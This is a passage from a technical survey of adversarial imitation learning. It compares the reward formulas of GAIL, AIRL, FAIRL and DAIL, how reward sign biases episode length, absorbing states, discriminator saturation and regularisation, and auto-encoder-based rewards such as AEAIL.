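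FAIRL nevertheless worked well in Ghasemipour and colleagues' own experiments. With four demonstrations on Ant, it scored 6,607, compared with 6,024 for AIRL and 82 for behavioural cloning, although they note that careful tuning can make either FAIRL or AIRL the better of the two. Cloning also minimises a KL divergence from expert to policy, but only over actions in the expert's states. FAIRL uses the same direction of KL divergence and did far better, so they attribute the advantage of adversarial methods over cloning to matching the states the expert visits.

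### How the sign changes the length of an episode

Many tasks end early, for example when a robot falls over or reaches its goal, and standard implementations then give zero reward for the remaining time. In these tasks, dropping a constant from the reward can change which behavior earns the most. If the reward is positive at every step, the agent gains by prolonging the episode, and if it is negative at every step, the agent gains by ending the episode, even by falling over.

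*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the first problem with three states. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. Another policy goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and then to the goal. For an ideal discriminator trained on these two, GAIL's reward is 0.69 for moving from 1 to 2, 1.10 for the final move to the goal, and zero for going back. (The paper prints the first two as 0.3 and 0.477, which are base-10 logarithms.) With a discount factor of 0.99, the total discounted reward is 1.78 for the expert's route and 2.44 for the detour.

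The incentive can be much larger. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) considers a perfect discriminator that gives a reward of R for the expert's action and zero for any other. The expert's last action receives R and ends the episode. An agent that alternates between a wrong action and a right one never finishes, and receives γR + γ³R + …, or γR/(1 − γ²). This exceeds R when γ is above 0.618, and is about 50R at γ = 0.99.

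The same bias makes a method look better than it is on tasks where the aim is to survive. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator on Hopper with one that always outputs 0.5, so that GAIL's formula gave a reward of 0.69 for every step, whatever the agent did. Without any demonstrations, the agent reached a return of about 1,000, which was roughly a third of the expert's and better than behavioural cloning's. A good score on Hopper is therefore weak evidence that a reward contains information about the expert.

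AIRL's reward can take either sign, and Jena and colleagues show that if a perfect discriminator gives R for expert actions and −R for others, the agent gains nothing by looping or quitting early. But early in training the discriminator easily recognises almost everything the policy does, so ℓ is negative nearly everywhere and the agent learns to end the episode. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) compared eight formulas using GAIL's discriminator and five expert trajectories. The table gives scaled returns for five of the formulas.

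| Reward | Ant | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| softplus(ℓ) | 1.10 | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| D | 1.11 | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| ℓ | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.11 | 0.91 |
| log D | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.10 | 0.89 |
| e^D | −0.01 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 1.11 | 0.91 |

ℓ and log D did no better than random actions on Ant, Hopper and Walker2d, where episodes end when the robot falls. On HalfCheetah and Reacher, where all episodes run to the time limit, the choice of reward made almost no difference. The last row shows that a positive reward is not always enough. Since D lies between 0 and 1, e^D gives a reward of at least 1 even for behaviour that is obviously not the expert's, and Wang suspects that this harms the early stages of training.

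Current applications still have this problem. *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues, 2025) uses AIRL's reward to train simulated drivers whose episodes end when they crash or leave the road. The average reward is usually negative, so the drivers tend to end their episodes as soon as they can. An earlier method added a constant 5 to every reward, but the incentive to avoid crashing then weakens as the discriminator becomes more accurate and gives lower rewards. The paper instead recomputes the constant in every round of training to keep the average reward at a chosen target. This amounts to a survival bonus chosen by the designer, which is reasonable for driving but would be wrong for a task that the agent should finish quickly.

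### A learned reward for the end of the episode

Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), the method of Kostrikov and colleagues, lets the demonstrations determine whether ending an episode is good or bad. When an episode ends, DAC adds a move to an artificial "absorbing" state, which then leads only to itself. One extra number in the state description is 1 in the absorbing state and 0 elsewhere, and all the other numbers in the absorbing state are 0. DAC adds these moves to both the expert's and the agent's episodes, so the discriminator learns a reward r_end for being in the absorbing state. The final real step is then worth

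r(s,a) + γ·r_end / (1 − γ)

in place of r(s,a) alone. An agent that falls over early spends more time in the absorbing state than the expert does, so ℓ is negative there and r_end is low. An agent that dawdles on a task that the expert finishes quickly spends less time there, which makes r_end high.

In the three-state example, this reverses the ranking. With an ideal discriminator based on discounted visits, GAIL's formula now gives the expert's route a total of 70.0 and the detour 69.0. Both totals are large because the absorbing state gives a reward of about 0.70 per step forever. A program could also use the formula above to add r_end directly to the last step's reward, but Kostrikov and colleagues found this much less stable than storing the extra moves as data.

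They also tested the repair on a simulated robot arm, using 600 demonstrations people recorded in virtual reality. The arm had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, in as few steps as possible. GAIL's reward failed completely without the absorbing state, while DAC quickly learned to imitate the demonstrators.

The repair has a weakness when an episode can end either well or badly. Jena and colleagues point out that all endings lead to the same absorbing state, so success and failure receive the same reward there. If that reward makes up most of the return, opening the wrong door can earn nearly as much as opening the right one. In their grid-world tasks with several endings, DAC learned poor policies and AIRL's formula did better. They used their own version of DAC, which learns only from fresh data, so the comparison does not cover the original method.

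DAC's other change reduces the amount of practice the agent needs. GAIL needs so much because it discards each batch of experience after one update. DAC stores all its experience in a replay buffer and trains the policy with TD3, an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from actions chosen by earlier versions of the policy. Each time DAC draws an old step from the buffer, it recalculates the reward with the latest discriminator. Reusing experience this way cut the practice needed by a factor of about 10 on average, and within the first million steps DAC outperformed GAIL on every MuJoCo task tested.

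The discriminator also trains on the buffer, so it compares the expert with a mixture of all the policies so far, and its logit is no longer the ℓ of the current policy. In theory, weighting each stored step by how likely the current policy is to produce it, relative to the mixture, would correct this. Kostrikov and colleagues left out these weights because estimating them is hard and using them can make the updates very noisy. The method worked well without them. The divergences in the first table therefore describe only approximately what DAC minimises.

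### AIRL and rewards that transfer

Like GAIL's reward, the other three become uniform once the policy matches the expert, so they cannot train another agent, as *f-IRL* (2020) points out for FAIRL. Fu and colleagues designed AIRL to recover a reusable reward by building the policy's own action probabilities into the discriminator:

D = e^f / (e^f + π(a|s))

The logit of this discriminator is f − log π(a|s), where f is a learned function, and the policy receives this logit as its reward. The term −log π(a|s) adds an entropy bonus to the return under f. When training ends, the logit is zero, but f equals log π_expert(a|s), so it still ranks the expert's actions.

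In the two-action example, f is −0.22 for A and −1.61 for B. If the expert's choices of B are mistakes, a policy that maximises f plus entropy copies them, as GAIL's does, but a policy that maximises f alone always chooses A. A second stage of training that maximises f alone can therefore remove mistakes that are random and rarer than the right action, but not systematic ones, because f is highest for those.

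A reward of this form transfers poorly to a changed environment, because it supervises each action according to how good it was in the old one. In a maze, it rewards turning left where the expert turned left, even after a wall has closed that route. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

where s′ is the next state. The terms with h form a shaping term. Over a whole episode their discounted sum is −h(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, because all the later values cancel. A shaping term therefore never changes which policy is best in a given environment, and for the same reason, demonstrations alone cannot separate it from the true reward. The aim of the split is for h to take up everything that depends on how the environment responds to actions, so that g contains only the expert's goal.

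Fu and colleagues proved that g then equals the true reward plus a constant, under these conditions:

- The true reward depends only on the state, and so does g.
- Each action has a predictable result.
- The expert is optimal for the true reward plus entropy, and training reaches its ideal end point.
- The environment is "decomposable". Two states are linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step, and chains of such links must connect all the states.

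The decomposability condition prevents shaping terms from being hidden in g(s). g(s) can include a shaping term only if the term does not depend on the action, so all the states that can follow s must have the same h. Two states are linked if both can follow the same state. If a chain of these links connects every pair of states, h is the same everywhere, and g(s) cannot include a shaping term that varies by state. The condition fails on a chessboard where each move goes to an adjacent square, because every move changes the color of the agent's square. h could then differ between black and white squares without being detected. Letting the agent stay where it is restores the condition.

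The recovered reward depends heavily on the requirement that it be a function of the state alone. For the vehicle on the path, this requirement amounts to assuming that the expert values being on the path. If the expert values driving straight instead, the recovered reward is wrong.

In Fu and colleagues' experiments, state-only AIRL recovered the true reward in small random environments with 16 states and four actions. When the reward could also depend on the action, AIRL recovered a shaped version instead, and policies trained on that version after the environment changed were only slightly better than random ones. In a maze whose opening moved from one side to the other, state-only AIRL was the only method that consistently reached the goal.

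The harder test was a four-legged robot with its two front legs disabled and shrunk. An agent trained on the state-only reward learned to turn round and crawl with its hind legs, and scored 130. A policy that GAIL had trained on the intact robot scored −59, while an agent trained on the true reward scored 315, so the learned reward transferred only partly. The state-only restriction also lowered the score when the training and test environments were the same. On HalfCheetah, state-only AIRL scored 892, compared with 1,840 for the unrestricted version and 1,643 for GAIL. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used algebra to re-examine the conditions on the environment and proposed a hybrid framework to improve transfer.

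### Comparing the formulas on synthetic demonstrations

Single experiments are hard to compare because a method's score depends on many implementation details. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents with randomly chosen settings on ten tasks, including five MuJoCo locomotion tasks and several for a simulated five-fingered hand. For each reward formula, they report the 95th percentile of performance, roughly what a user could expect from the best of 13 random settings. The scores average performance over all of training, so they favour methods that learn quickly.

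FAIRL did so much worse than the others in a first round that Orsini and colleagues left it out of the main experiment. Most of the gap occurred with off-policy algorithms, and limiting the size of the rewards helped considerably. The researchers suspect that the exponential in FAIRL's formula produces extreme values. Another possible cause is that FAIRL can reward the wrong action even when all the values are small, as in the two-action example.

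The results for the remaining formulas confirm the role of sign. On tasks with variable-length episodes, GAIL's reward was far ahead without an absorbing state, but adding one eliminated its lead. With the absorbing state, AIRL's reward was the best in every task where the demonstrations came from a trained agent. The log D reward was only marginally worse, and GAIL's fell behind on Humanoid and on a task that involves turning a pen in the hand. When people recorded the demonstrations, GAIL's reward was ahead.

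AIRL's good results came from its reward formula rather than its special discriminator. Including log π(a|s) in the discriminator significantly reduced performance, mainly with the off-policy algorithm SAC, and the shaping term made little difference. Both terms were designed to recover a reward, so a standard discriminator with ℓ as the reward is simpler for plain imitation.

### DAIL: searching for a better formula

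The four formulas come from mathematical definitions of distance that don't account for training stability, so practitioners often adjust them by hand. For example, *Unlocking the Potential of Soft Actor-Critic for Imitation Learning* (2025) trains walking robots using a formula that keeps the discriminator reward between 0 and 1. Chirra and colleagues automated the choice of formula.

Their search began with the four formulas in the first table. In each of ten generations, a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, received 20 pairs of formulas as program code, together with their scores, and wrote one new formula for each pair. The program then trained agents with each new formula on SpaceInvaders, in a simplified version from the MinAtar suite of small arcade games. It scored the formula by the Wasserstein distance between the trained agent's behaviour and the expert's, and kept the ten best formulas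 for the next generation. The search evaluated 200 candidates in about three hours. The winner, which defines the method DAIL (discovered adversarial imitation learning), was

r = 0.5 · σ(ℓ) · (tanh(ℓ) + 1)

Since 0.5·(tanh(ℓ) + 1) equals σ(2ℓ), this is a product of two sigmoids. It lies between 0 and 1, and equals 0.002, 0.25 and 0.64 at ℓ = −2, 0 and 1. On SpaceInvaders it reduced the Wasserstein distance by 20% and raised the scaled return by 12.5% compared with GAIL, the best of the original four.

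Chirra and colleagues attribute the gain to the values ℓ takes during training. Most of the policy's pairs had values between −1 and 0, with a tail of near-random behaviour reaching about −2. At −2, GAIL gives a reward of 0.13, about a fifth of what it gives for matching the expert, whereas for DAIL the fraction is less than a hundredth. Chirra and colleagues also tested the two sigmoids separately. Both did worse than the product, and σ(ℓ), which falls off most slowly, did worst.

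The formula also worked on tasks outside the search. On two other MinAtar games it clearly beat all four original formulas. On five MuJoCo tasks it had the highest mean, but its median was slightly below AIRL's, and AIRL did better on Reacher. DAIL still outperformed GAIL on SpaceInvaders when a different reinforcement learning algorithm trained the policy.

The MinAtar comparison partly reflects whether each formula's rewards are positive or negative. Chirra and colleagues gave all MuJoCo episodes the same length but let MinAtar episodes end early. AIRL and log D did badly on MinAtar, probably because their mostly negative rewards taught agents to end the game. Staying alive in these games lets the player keep scoring, so a search on SpaceInvaders would favour positive formulas whether or not they provide a better signal. DAIL's lead over GAIL is more informative because both use positive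 rewards.

That lead depends on which regularisation technique keeps the discriminator from fitting its data too closely. The table gives average scaled returns on three MinAtar games.

| Regularisation | DAIL | GAIL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Weight decay | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.85 | 0.73 |

DAIL scored higher than GAIL in three of the five regularisation settings, including the default, the gradient penalty. GAIL without regularisation did as well as DAIL with the gradient penalty. The choice of regularisation changed GAIL's score by up to 0.53, which is more than the difference between GAIL and DAIL under any single setting.

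Chirra and colleagues state that DAIL's formula matches no valid f-divergence and so has no theoretical guarantee. They are right if the reward must equal −f, as in their derivation of FAIRL's reward. If the reward is the slope −f′, as for GAIL and AIRL, DAIL's formula does match an f-divergence, because it always rises with ℓ and any such formula has a matching convex f. That divergence has no name, and a guarantee based on it would still require an ideal discriminator.

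## Why a classifier can be a poor teacher

Guarantees for adversarial imitation usually assume an ideal discriminator, but a discriminator can classify almost perfectly and still produce rewards that the policy cannot learn from. It may give all of the policy's behaviour the same score, or distinguish the expert from the policy by details unrelated to the task. Its output can also differ sharply between nearly identical states, and it changes whenever the policy does.

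### Saturation

In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) studied the first problem for image generation. They proved that if real and generated data lie in separate regions, or on thin surfaces that barely cross, some classifier separates them perfectly and has constant output around almost every data point. When they trained a new classifier against a fixed generator, its accuracy sometimes reached 100% in fewer than 50 updates, even when the generated images were already good.

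An image generator learns from the slope of the classifier's output, while an imitation policy receives only the output's value. The policy improves by comparing the rewards of different actions, so it learns nothing if every action earns the same reward.

Suppose a state is a single number x. The expert's states are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the policy's states are normally distributed around 1 with the same standard deviation. The policy sometimes reaches 0.9 and sometimes 1.1. Both are failures, but 0.9 is closer to the expert. The log density ratio is ℓ = 50 − 100x, which gives the first row of the table. The other rows show two ways of making the discriminator less sharp.

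| Discriminator | ℓ at 0.9 | ℓ at 1.1 | GAIL reward at 0.9 | GAIL reward at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | −40 | −60 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 9 × 10⁻²⁷ |
| Trained with noise of standard deviation 0.5 on its inputs | −1.5 | −2.3 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Slope of the logit limited to 1 | −0.4 | −0.6 | 0.51 | 0.44 |

With the ideal discriminator, GAIL's reward is practically zero at both 0.9 and 1.1. The less accurate discriminators in the lower rows are more useful for training because they give 0.9 a noticeably higher reward.

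AIRL's reward is ℓ itself, so in the first row it still favours 0.9. But that preference comes from the far tails of the normal distribution, and no finite set of demonstrations contains a state nine standard deviations from the mean. If the two distributions had hard edges, ℓ would be minus infinity at both points. A real network would output a finite number at each, but the classification loss would hardly affect which was higher. Changing the reward formula therefore helps only if the network happens to extrapolate sensibly.

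*PDM* (2026) describes early saturation of the discriminator in legged robots, where a few features can be enough to separate the reference motions from the policy's. Its remedy is to train a first policy to track the reference motions in the simulator, then use that policy's movements, with some randomness in the actions, as the expert data. The expert and policy data then come from the same robot model and physics. Physically feasible trajectories alone only slightly narrowed the gap between the logits for expert and policy data, but with random actions every input feature contributed to the discriminator's output. More action noise also made the tracking less accurate, which suggests that the reward then contained less information about the expert's motion.

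### Flat rewards and sparse rewards

A reward can also be the same for all failures because the task defines it that way. A robot might receive 1 for each step in which it holds a block in the air and 0 otherwise. This sparse reward is correct and does not change, but the agent may rarely come across it, so better exploration helps. A saturated discriminator's reward is flat even though some failures are closer to the expert's behaviour than others. The remedy is a different discriminator, because a less sharp classifier would give them different rewards.

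*Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) compared a learned reward with the true one in simulation. Robot arms had to lift, stack and insert objects using camera images and 100 human demonstrations per task. An agent trained on the true sparse reward, with the demonstrations in its replay buffer, solved only one of the four tasks. TRAIL, the paper's adversarial method, reached expert level on all four without the true reward. A learned reward can therefore work better than the true one if it distinguishes between degrees of failure.

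They also simulated a completely saturated classifier by fixing the reward at 1 for every expert frame and 0 for every agent frame. On block lifting, the agent still reached about half of TRAIL's score, presumably because the expert frames in the replay buffer raised the estimated value of agent states that resembled them. When two irrelevant blocks were on the table, the agent scored less than 5 out of a possible 200.

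### Irrelevant features

The extra blocks were part of a direct test of whether discriminators use irrelevant features. Żołna and colleagues argue that the problem gets worse as the agent improves. Early in training, the discriminator can identify the agent by its clumsy movements. Once those movements resemble the expert's, the discriminator must use the remaining differences, such as the lighting or the starting positions of objects. The agent cannot control these, so no action improves that part of its score. With GAIL's formula, a large negative contribution from such a feature also pushes the logit into the range where the reward is flat.

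The task was to lift a red block while a blue and a green one lay nearby. GAIL's discriminator learned to tell the expert from the agent perfectly by memorising the blocks' starting positions in the 100 demonstrations. To confirm this, the researchers started the agent's training episodes from those same positions, so that the positions no longer identified the expert, and the agent did much better. They also recorded 25 more demonstrations that the discriminator never trained on. The discriminator scored the training demonstrations close to 1 but the new ones below 0.5, so it classified expert behaviour as the agent's.

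TRAIL adds a constraint to the discriminator's training. It takes the first ten frames of expert and agent episodes, before either has done anything useful, so the discriminator can only tell them apart by irrelevant features. Whenever the discriminator classifies at least half of these frames correctly, TRAIL reverses the training objective on them, which makes the discriminator unlearn the features it used.

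The table compares TRAIL with a version of GAIL that uses early stopping. Both methods end an episode once the discriminator's score has stayed above that episode's median for ten steps, which keeps successful behaviour rare in the agent's data. Data augmentation randomly crops, rotates and recolours the images and adds noise to them. The figures are approximate best scores within 12 hours of training.

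| Task | Data augmentation | GAIL with early stopping | TRAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | yes | 165 | 155 |
| Lift | no | 115 | 165 |
| Lift with extra blocks | yes | 30 | 180 |
| Lift with extra blocks | no | 5 | 10 |

With extra blocks on the table, TRAIL's constraint made a large difference, but only when combined with data augmentation. Spectral normalisation, a general-purpose regulariser explained below, slightly improved GAIL, but GAIL still failed with extra blocks. A discriminator must be able to locate the red block in the image to judge the lifting, and the same ability lets it locate the other blocks. TRAIL works because the designer knows that the opening frames contain no information about the task. Its performance gradually declined when the constraint covered more than the first 20 frames.

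*Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) points out that a policy trained on irrelevant features can converge to a part of the state space where its behaviour is meaningless. A policy can also fail when the discriminator learns a relevant feature. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) trained GAIL on a robotic version of a tabletop game, and the discriminator's logit fell steadily as the player's peg moved away from the ball. The policy still played badly, probably because the logit varied so little that the reward was weak. The discriminator was far from saturated, with an accuracy of only 55–60%.

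### Sharp peaks in the reward

A discriminator that fits the demonstrations too closely gives high rewards at the recorded points and low ones right beside them. In *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020) argue that off-policy adversarial imitation needs a Lipschitz-continuous reward, meaning one that never changes by more than a constant k per unit of change in its input.

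Off-policy methods train a second network, the critic, to predict the total future reward after each action, and the policy learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. The critic's training target is the next reward plus its own prediction for the following state. Summing the rewards over a whole episode would average out an isolated peak in the learned reward, but this target includes only one reward, so the peak carries over into the critic's predictions. A deterministic policy may then settle on an action that the critic rates highly only because of the peak.

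Small differences can also grow over time. If two nearby states stay equally far apart and the discount factor γ is 0.99, their total discounted future rewards can differ by up to 100 times the limit on a single step's difference. If the states move apart by 2% per step, the growth outpaces the discounting (0.99 × 1.02 is more than 1), and there is no finite limit on the difference. Blondé and colleagues call this compounding variations, by analogy with the compounding errors of behavioural cloning.

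GAIL's formula can also turn a discriminator error into a very large reward. If the discriminator wrongly assigns D = 0.999999 to a poor action, the reward is 13.8, about twenty times the reward for a perfect match. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes CREDO, a method that caps the reward at a fixed threshold. In the 500,000-agent study, Orsini and colleagues found that capping brought only small gains for GAIL's formula.

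### A reward that keeps changing

The reward has to change during training, or the policy in the two-action example would end up always choosing A. But the critic must then predict a sum of rewards that keep changing. Blondé and colleagues tried two standard methods of rescaling returns to a steady range. Neither helped, and both did significantly worse than no rescaling on Hopper and Walker2d, probably because the running averages used for rescaling still included rewards from discriminators that were long out of date.

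The changing reward also weakens the case for starting from a cloned policy, which Ho and Ermon had suggested. Orsini and colleagues found that such a policy usually got worse quickly at first, because the discriminator and the critic were still untrained, and that starting from it helped very little overall in most tasks. A more radical solution, used in *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (Diwan, Urain and colleagues, 2025), is to learn the reward from the demonstrations before training the policy.

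In *C-GAIL*, Luo, Pearce and colleagues (2024) used control theory to study whether GAIL's training can settle. They wrote equations for how the discriminator and the policy change over time, and found that training with an entropy bonus cannot stay at the point where the policy matches the expert and D is ½ everywhere. The discriminator's reward is the same everywhere at that point, so only the bonus affects the policy, making it more random. In the two-action example, an entropy weight of 0.1 moves the resting point from the expert's probability of 0.8 to about 0.76.

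C-GAIL adds a penalty of (k/2)·(D − ½)² to the discriminator's loss, where k sets the strength. This pulls D towards ½ on both expert and policy data. With four demonstrations, adding the penalty to DAC made it converge five times faster on Hopper and twice as fast on HalfCheetah, and reduced the oscillation in returns about tenfold on Ant. By the end of training, the Wasserstein distance between the policy's states and the expert's was less than half what it was with DAC alone on all five tasks. Final returns changed less. With ordinary GAIL, the penalty raised the average return from 2,087 to 2,411 on Ant, where the expert scored 2,408, but raised it by only 2% on Hopper and Walker2d.

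The theory only partly explains these gains. The stability proof covers a simplified one-step setting and needs a second penalty that uses the expert's action probabilities, which the learner does not have. The practical method omits this penalty and has no guarantee. Setting the entropy weight to zero also restores the resting point, and the TD3 algorithm that DAC uses already has no entropy bonus. C-GAIL's success with DAC therefore probably comes from keeping the discriminator's outputs moderate, as other regularisers do.

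### How the regularisers work

Four common techniques limit how sharply the discriminator can separate the data:

- A gradient penalty picks random points on the lines between expert and policy samples and adds λ·(slope − k)² to the loss, where the slope is the size of the discriminator's gradient at that point and k is usually 0 or 1. The last row of the one-dimensional example shows the effect of such a limit. Blondé and colleagues also tried penalising only slopes above k and got similar results, so an upper limit on the slope is enough.
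- Spectral normalisation divides each layer's weight matrix by the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch an input. This limits the slope everywhere, whereas the gradient penalty acts only where it samples.
- Dropout switches off a random selection of inputs and hidden units at each training step, so the discriminator cannot base its whole decision on one of them.
- Weight decay shrinks the weights a little at every update, which indirectly limits how fast the output can change.

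*Variational Discriminator Bottleneck* (Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues, 2018) proposes limiting how much information the discriminator receives. An encoder network turns each state into a normal distribution over 128 numbers, and the discriminator classifies a random sample from that distribution. The average KL divergence between these distributions and a standard normal distribution may not exceed 0.5 nats. Perfectly separating two equally common classes takes one bit, or 0.69 nats, so this limit makes perfect classification impossible.

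The method, called VAIL when applied to imitation, works like adding noise to the inputs in the one-dimensional example, but adjusts the amount of noise automatically. A penalty weight rises when the encoder passes on more information than a set limit and falls when it passes on less. When the weight was fixed instead, a small value performed the same as GAIL, while a large value sped up early learning but led to a worse final policy.

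Peng and colleagues tested VAIL on a simulated humanoid that had to copy a single motion-capture clip of each skill. The table gives the average joint-angle error, in radians, over three training runs.

| Skill | GAIL | GAIL + input noise | GAIL + gradient penalty | VAIL | VAIL + gradient penalty | Hand-designed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
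| Cartwheel | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Dance | 1.31 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Run | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Spin kick | 1.07 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

VAIL cut GAIL's error by about half or more on every skill except running, where GAIL was already accurate. Adding ordinary noise to the inputs helped less reliably and made the cartwheel and running slightly worse. VAIL was also the only method tested that learned to run from a video.

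The bottleneck can also make a learned reward easier to reuse. The researchers recovered rewards in an S-shaped maze, then used them to train new agents in its mirror image. Agents trained on AIRL's reward earned a return of about zero. Those trained on the reward from AIRL with the bottleneck and a gradient penalty earned 156.5, about the same as an expert trained on the true reward.

### How much survives good tuning

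Orsini and colleagues compared seven regularisers. Spectral normalisation performed best overall, with the gradient penalty, dropout and weight decay only slightly behind. They had not seen dropout or weight decay used in adversarial imitation before. Both worked best at high strengths. The best dropout rates were 50% for inputs and 75% for hidden units, and the best weight decay coefficient was 10, far above the values usual in supervised learning.

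They then fixed the other settings at their best values and trained 30 agents for each regulariser and task. Regularisation brought little or no improvement on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, but it did matter on Humanoid and on the tasks with a five-fingered hand.

Without an explicit regulariser, the best learning rate for the discriminator was 10⁻⁶, which is 100 to 300 times lower than the agent's 10⁻⁴ to 3 × 10⁻⁴. A discriminator that learns this slowly cannot follow every small difference between the two sets of data, so Orsini and colleagues suspect that the low rate acts as a regulariser. A comparison that gives every method the same learning rate may therefore exaggerate the benefit of explicit regularisation.

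These results conflict with the claim by Blondé and colleagues that a Lipschitz constraint on the reward is necessary. They had limited that claim to their own setup and modest computing budget, and in a later version they replied that dropout and weight decay also encourage smoothness indirectly. The reply is fair for those two techniques, but it does not cover the agents that did well with no regulariser. The evidence supports the weaker claim that something must keep the discriminator from becoming too sharp, and that a low learning rate can be enough on easier tasks.

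On standard locomotion tasks with clean demonstrations, good tuning removes most of the harm from saturation and sharp peaks. Human demonstrations are harder to learn from. On the two tasks where Orsini and colleagues had them, regularisation mattered more, and smaller discriminators with lower learning rates worked better, probably because human recordings contain more quirks to overfit. The best regulariser on these tasks was PUGAIL, which treats the policy's data as a mixture of expert-like and other behaviour instead of labelling all of it non-expert.

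Reducing saturation does not always improve the policy either. *TAD* (2026), which trains robot policies that take images and language as input, combined AIRL's reward with weight decay, a replay buffer and a simpler discriminator input. The discriminator's accuracy settled at about 78%, but the policy's success rate stayed near the baseline, at 26.2%. In another run, replacing the reward with random numbers produced a temporary peak of 42% success, measured while the policy was still sampling its actions at random. A brief improvement during training is therefore poor evidence that a discriminator's reward is improving the policy.

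Benchmark scores also don't reflect the difficulty of tuning without the true reward. Orsini and colleagues chose the best settings by measuring each agent's return under that reward, which someone with only demonstrations does not have.

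## Using reconstruction error as the reward

The regularisers in the previous section limit how sharply the classifier can separate the data. Another option is to replace the classifier with an auto-encoder, a network that compresses its input into a short code and is trained to reconstruct the input from that code. The reconstruction error is the squared difference between the input and its reconstruction. An auto-encoder trained on the expert's state-action pairs usually reconstructs similar pairs well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the reward can be set high where the error is low.

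### Energy-based GANs

The idea comes from image generation. Zhao, Mathieu and LeCun (2016), in *Energy-based Generative Adversarial Networks*, had the discriminator compute an energy, which is a number that should be low for real images and high for everything else. It does not have to be a probability. They used an auto-encoder's reconstruction error as the energy. For a real image x and a generated image x′, the discriminator's loss is

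energy(x) + max(0, m − energy(x′))

where m is a fixed positive margin. The generator's loss is simply energy(x′).

With a margin of m = 10, a generated image with energy 4 adds 6 to the discriminator's loss, and one with energy 12 adds nothing. Without the margin, the auto-encoder could lower its loss without limit by reconstructing generated images ever more poorly. The survey *How Generative Adversarial Networks and Their Variants Work* (2017) says the margin stabilises training because images whose energy is already above it don't affect the discriminator's loss. The right margin depends on the data. Zhao and colleagues used 20 for faces and 80 for bedrooms, and found that training became unstable if the margin was too large and that the generated images tended to be less varied if it was too small.

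"Energy-based Generative Adversarial Network" gives two reasons for using an auto-encoder as the discriminator instead of a classifier. First, a classifier has only two possible targets, "real" and "generated", so the examples in a batch tend to push its weights in similar directions. An auto-encoder's target is the whole image, so different examples push its weights in different directions. Second, an auto-encoder can learn something about real images without seeing any generated ones, whereas a classifier trained on only one class has nothing to learn.

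An auto-encoder can learn to copy any input, which makes the energy zero everywhere. Designers normally prevent this by restricting the latent code. In an energy-based GAN, the generated images also help because the loss pushes their energy up.

To test stability, Zhao and colleagues trained 512 energy-based GANs and 6,144 ordinary GANs on handwritten digits, varying the number and size of layers. The energy-based GANs produced good digits more reliably. The ordinary GANs also varied in learning rate and optimiser, while the energy-based ones all used the same settings. However, the researchers reached the same conclusion when they compared the energy-based GANs with smaller groups of ordinary GANs that shared one learning rate and one pair of optimisers.

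### The ideal energy is a yes-or-no answer

The proof that energy-based GANs can reach the right solution also implies that the best energy takes only two values, which is awkward for the idea that they provide a richer signal. At a point where real images have density a and generated images have density b, an energy of y, between 0 and m, contributes a·y + b·(m − y) to the expected loss. This is a straight line in y with slope a − b, so the best energy is 0 where real images are at least as common as generated ones and m where they are rarer.

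In the earlier two-action example, where the expert chooses A with probability 0.8, the ideal energy is 0 for A and m for B whether the policy chooses A with probability 0.5 or 0.79. The outputs of GAIL's ideal classifier for A and B are far apart in the first case and nearly equal in the second. An ideal energy function therefore shows only whether the expert's or the policy's density is higher, while an ideal classifier also shows by how much.

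*Wasserstein GAN* reaches the same conclusion by a different argument, proving that the generator's loss approaches the total variation distance as the energy-based discriminator approaches its optimum. Total variation saturates in the same way as the Jensen-Shannon divergence, so training the discriminator to its optimum makes the generator's gradients vanish, as in an ordinary GAN. When the generator matches the data, the energy is constant everywhere, as GAIL's reward is. Any advantage of an energy-based GAN must therefore come from discriminators that have not reached the optimum.

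### AEAIL's reward and training loop

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Auto-Encoding Adversarial Imitation Learning*, brought the auto-encoder into imitation learning. Their method, AEAIL, feeds the state and the action into the auto-encoder together. Writing E(s,a) for the reconstruction error, the reward is

r(s,a) = 1 / (1 + E(s,a))

An error of 0.01 gives a reward of 0.99, an error of 1 gives 0.5, and an error of 9 gives 0.1. The auto-encoder's loss is

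average r over the policy's pairs − average r over the expert's pairs

Minimising it lowers the error on expert pairs and raises the error on the policy's pairs. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the state-action pairs it visits.
2. Adjust the auto-encoder's weights by a gradient step that reduces the loss.
3. Clip the weights, so that any weight above 0.99 becomes 0.99 and any below −0.99 becomes −0.99.
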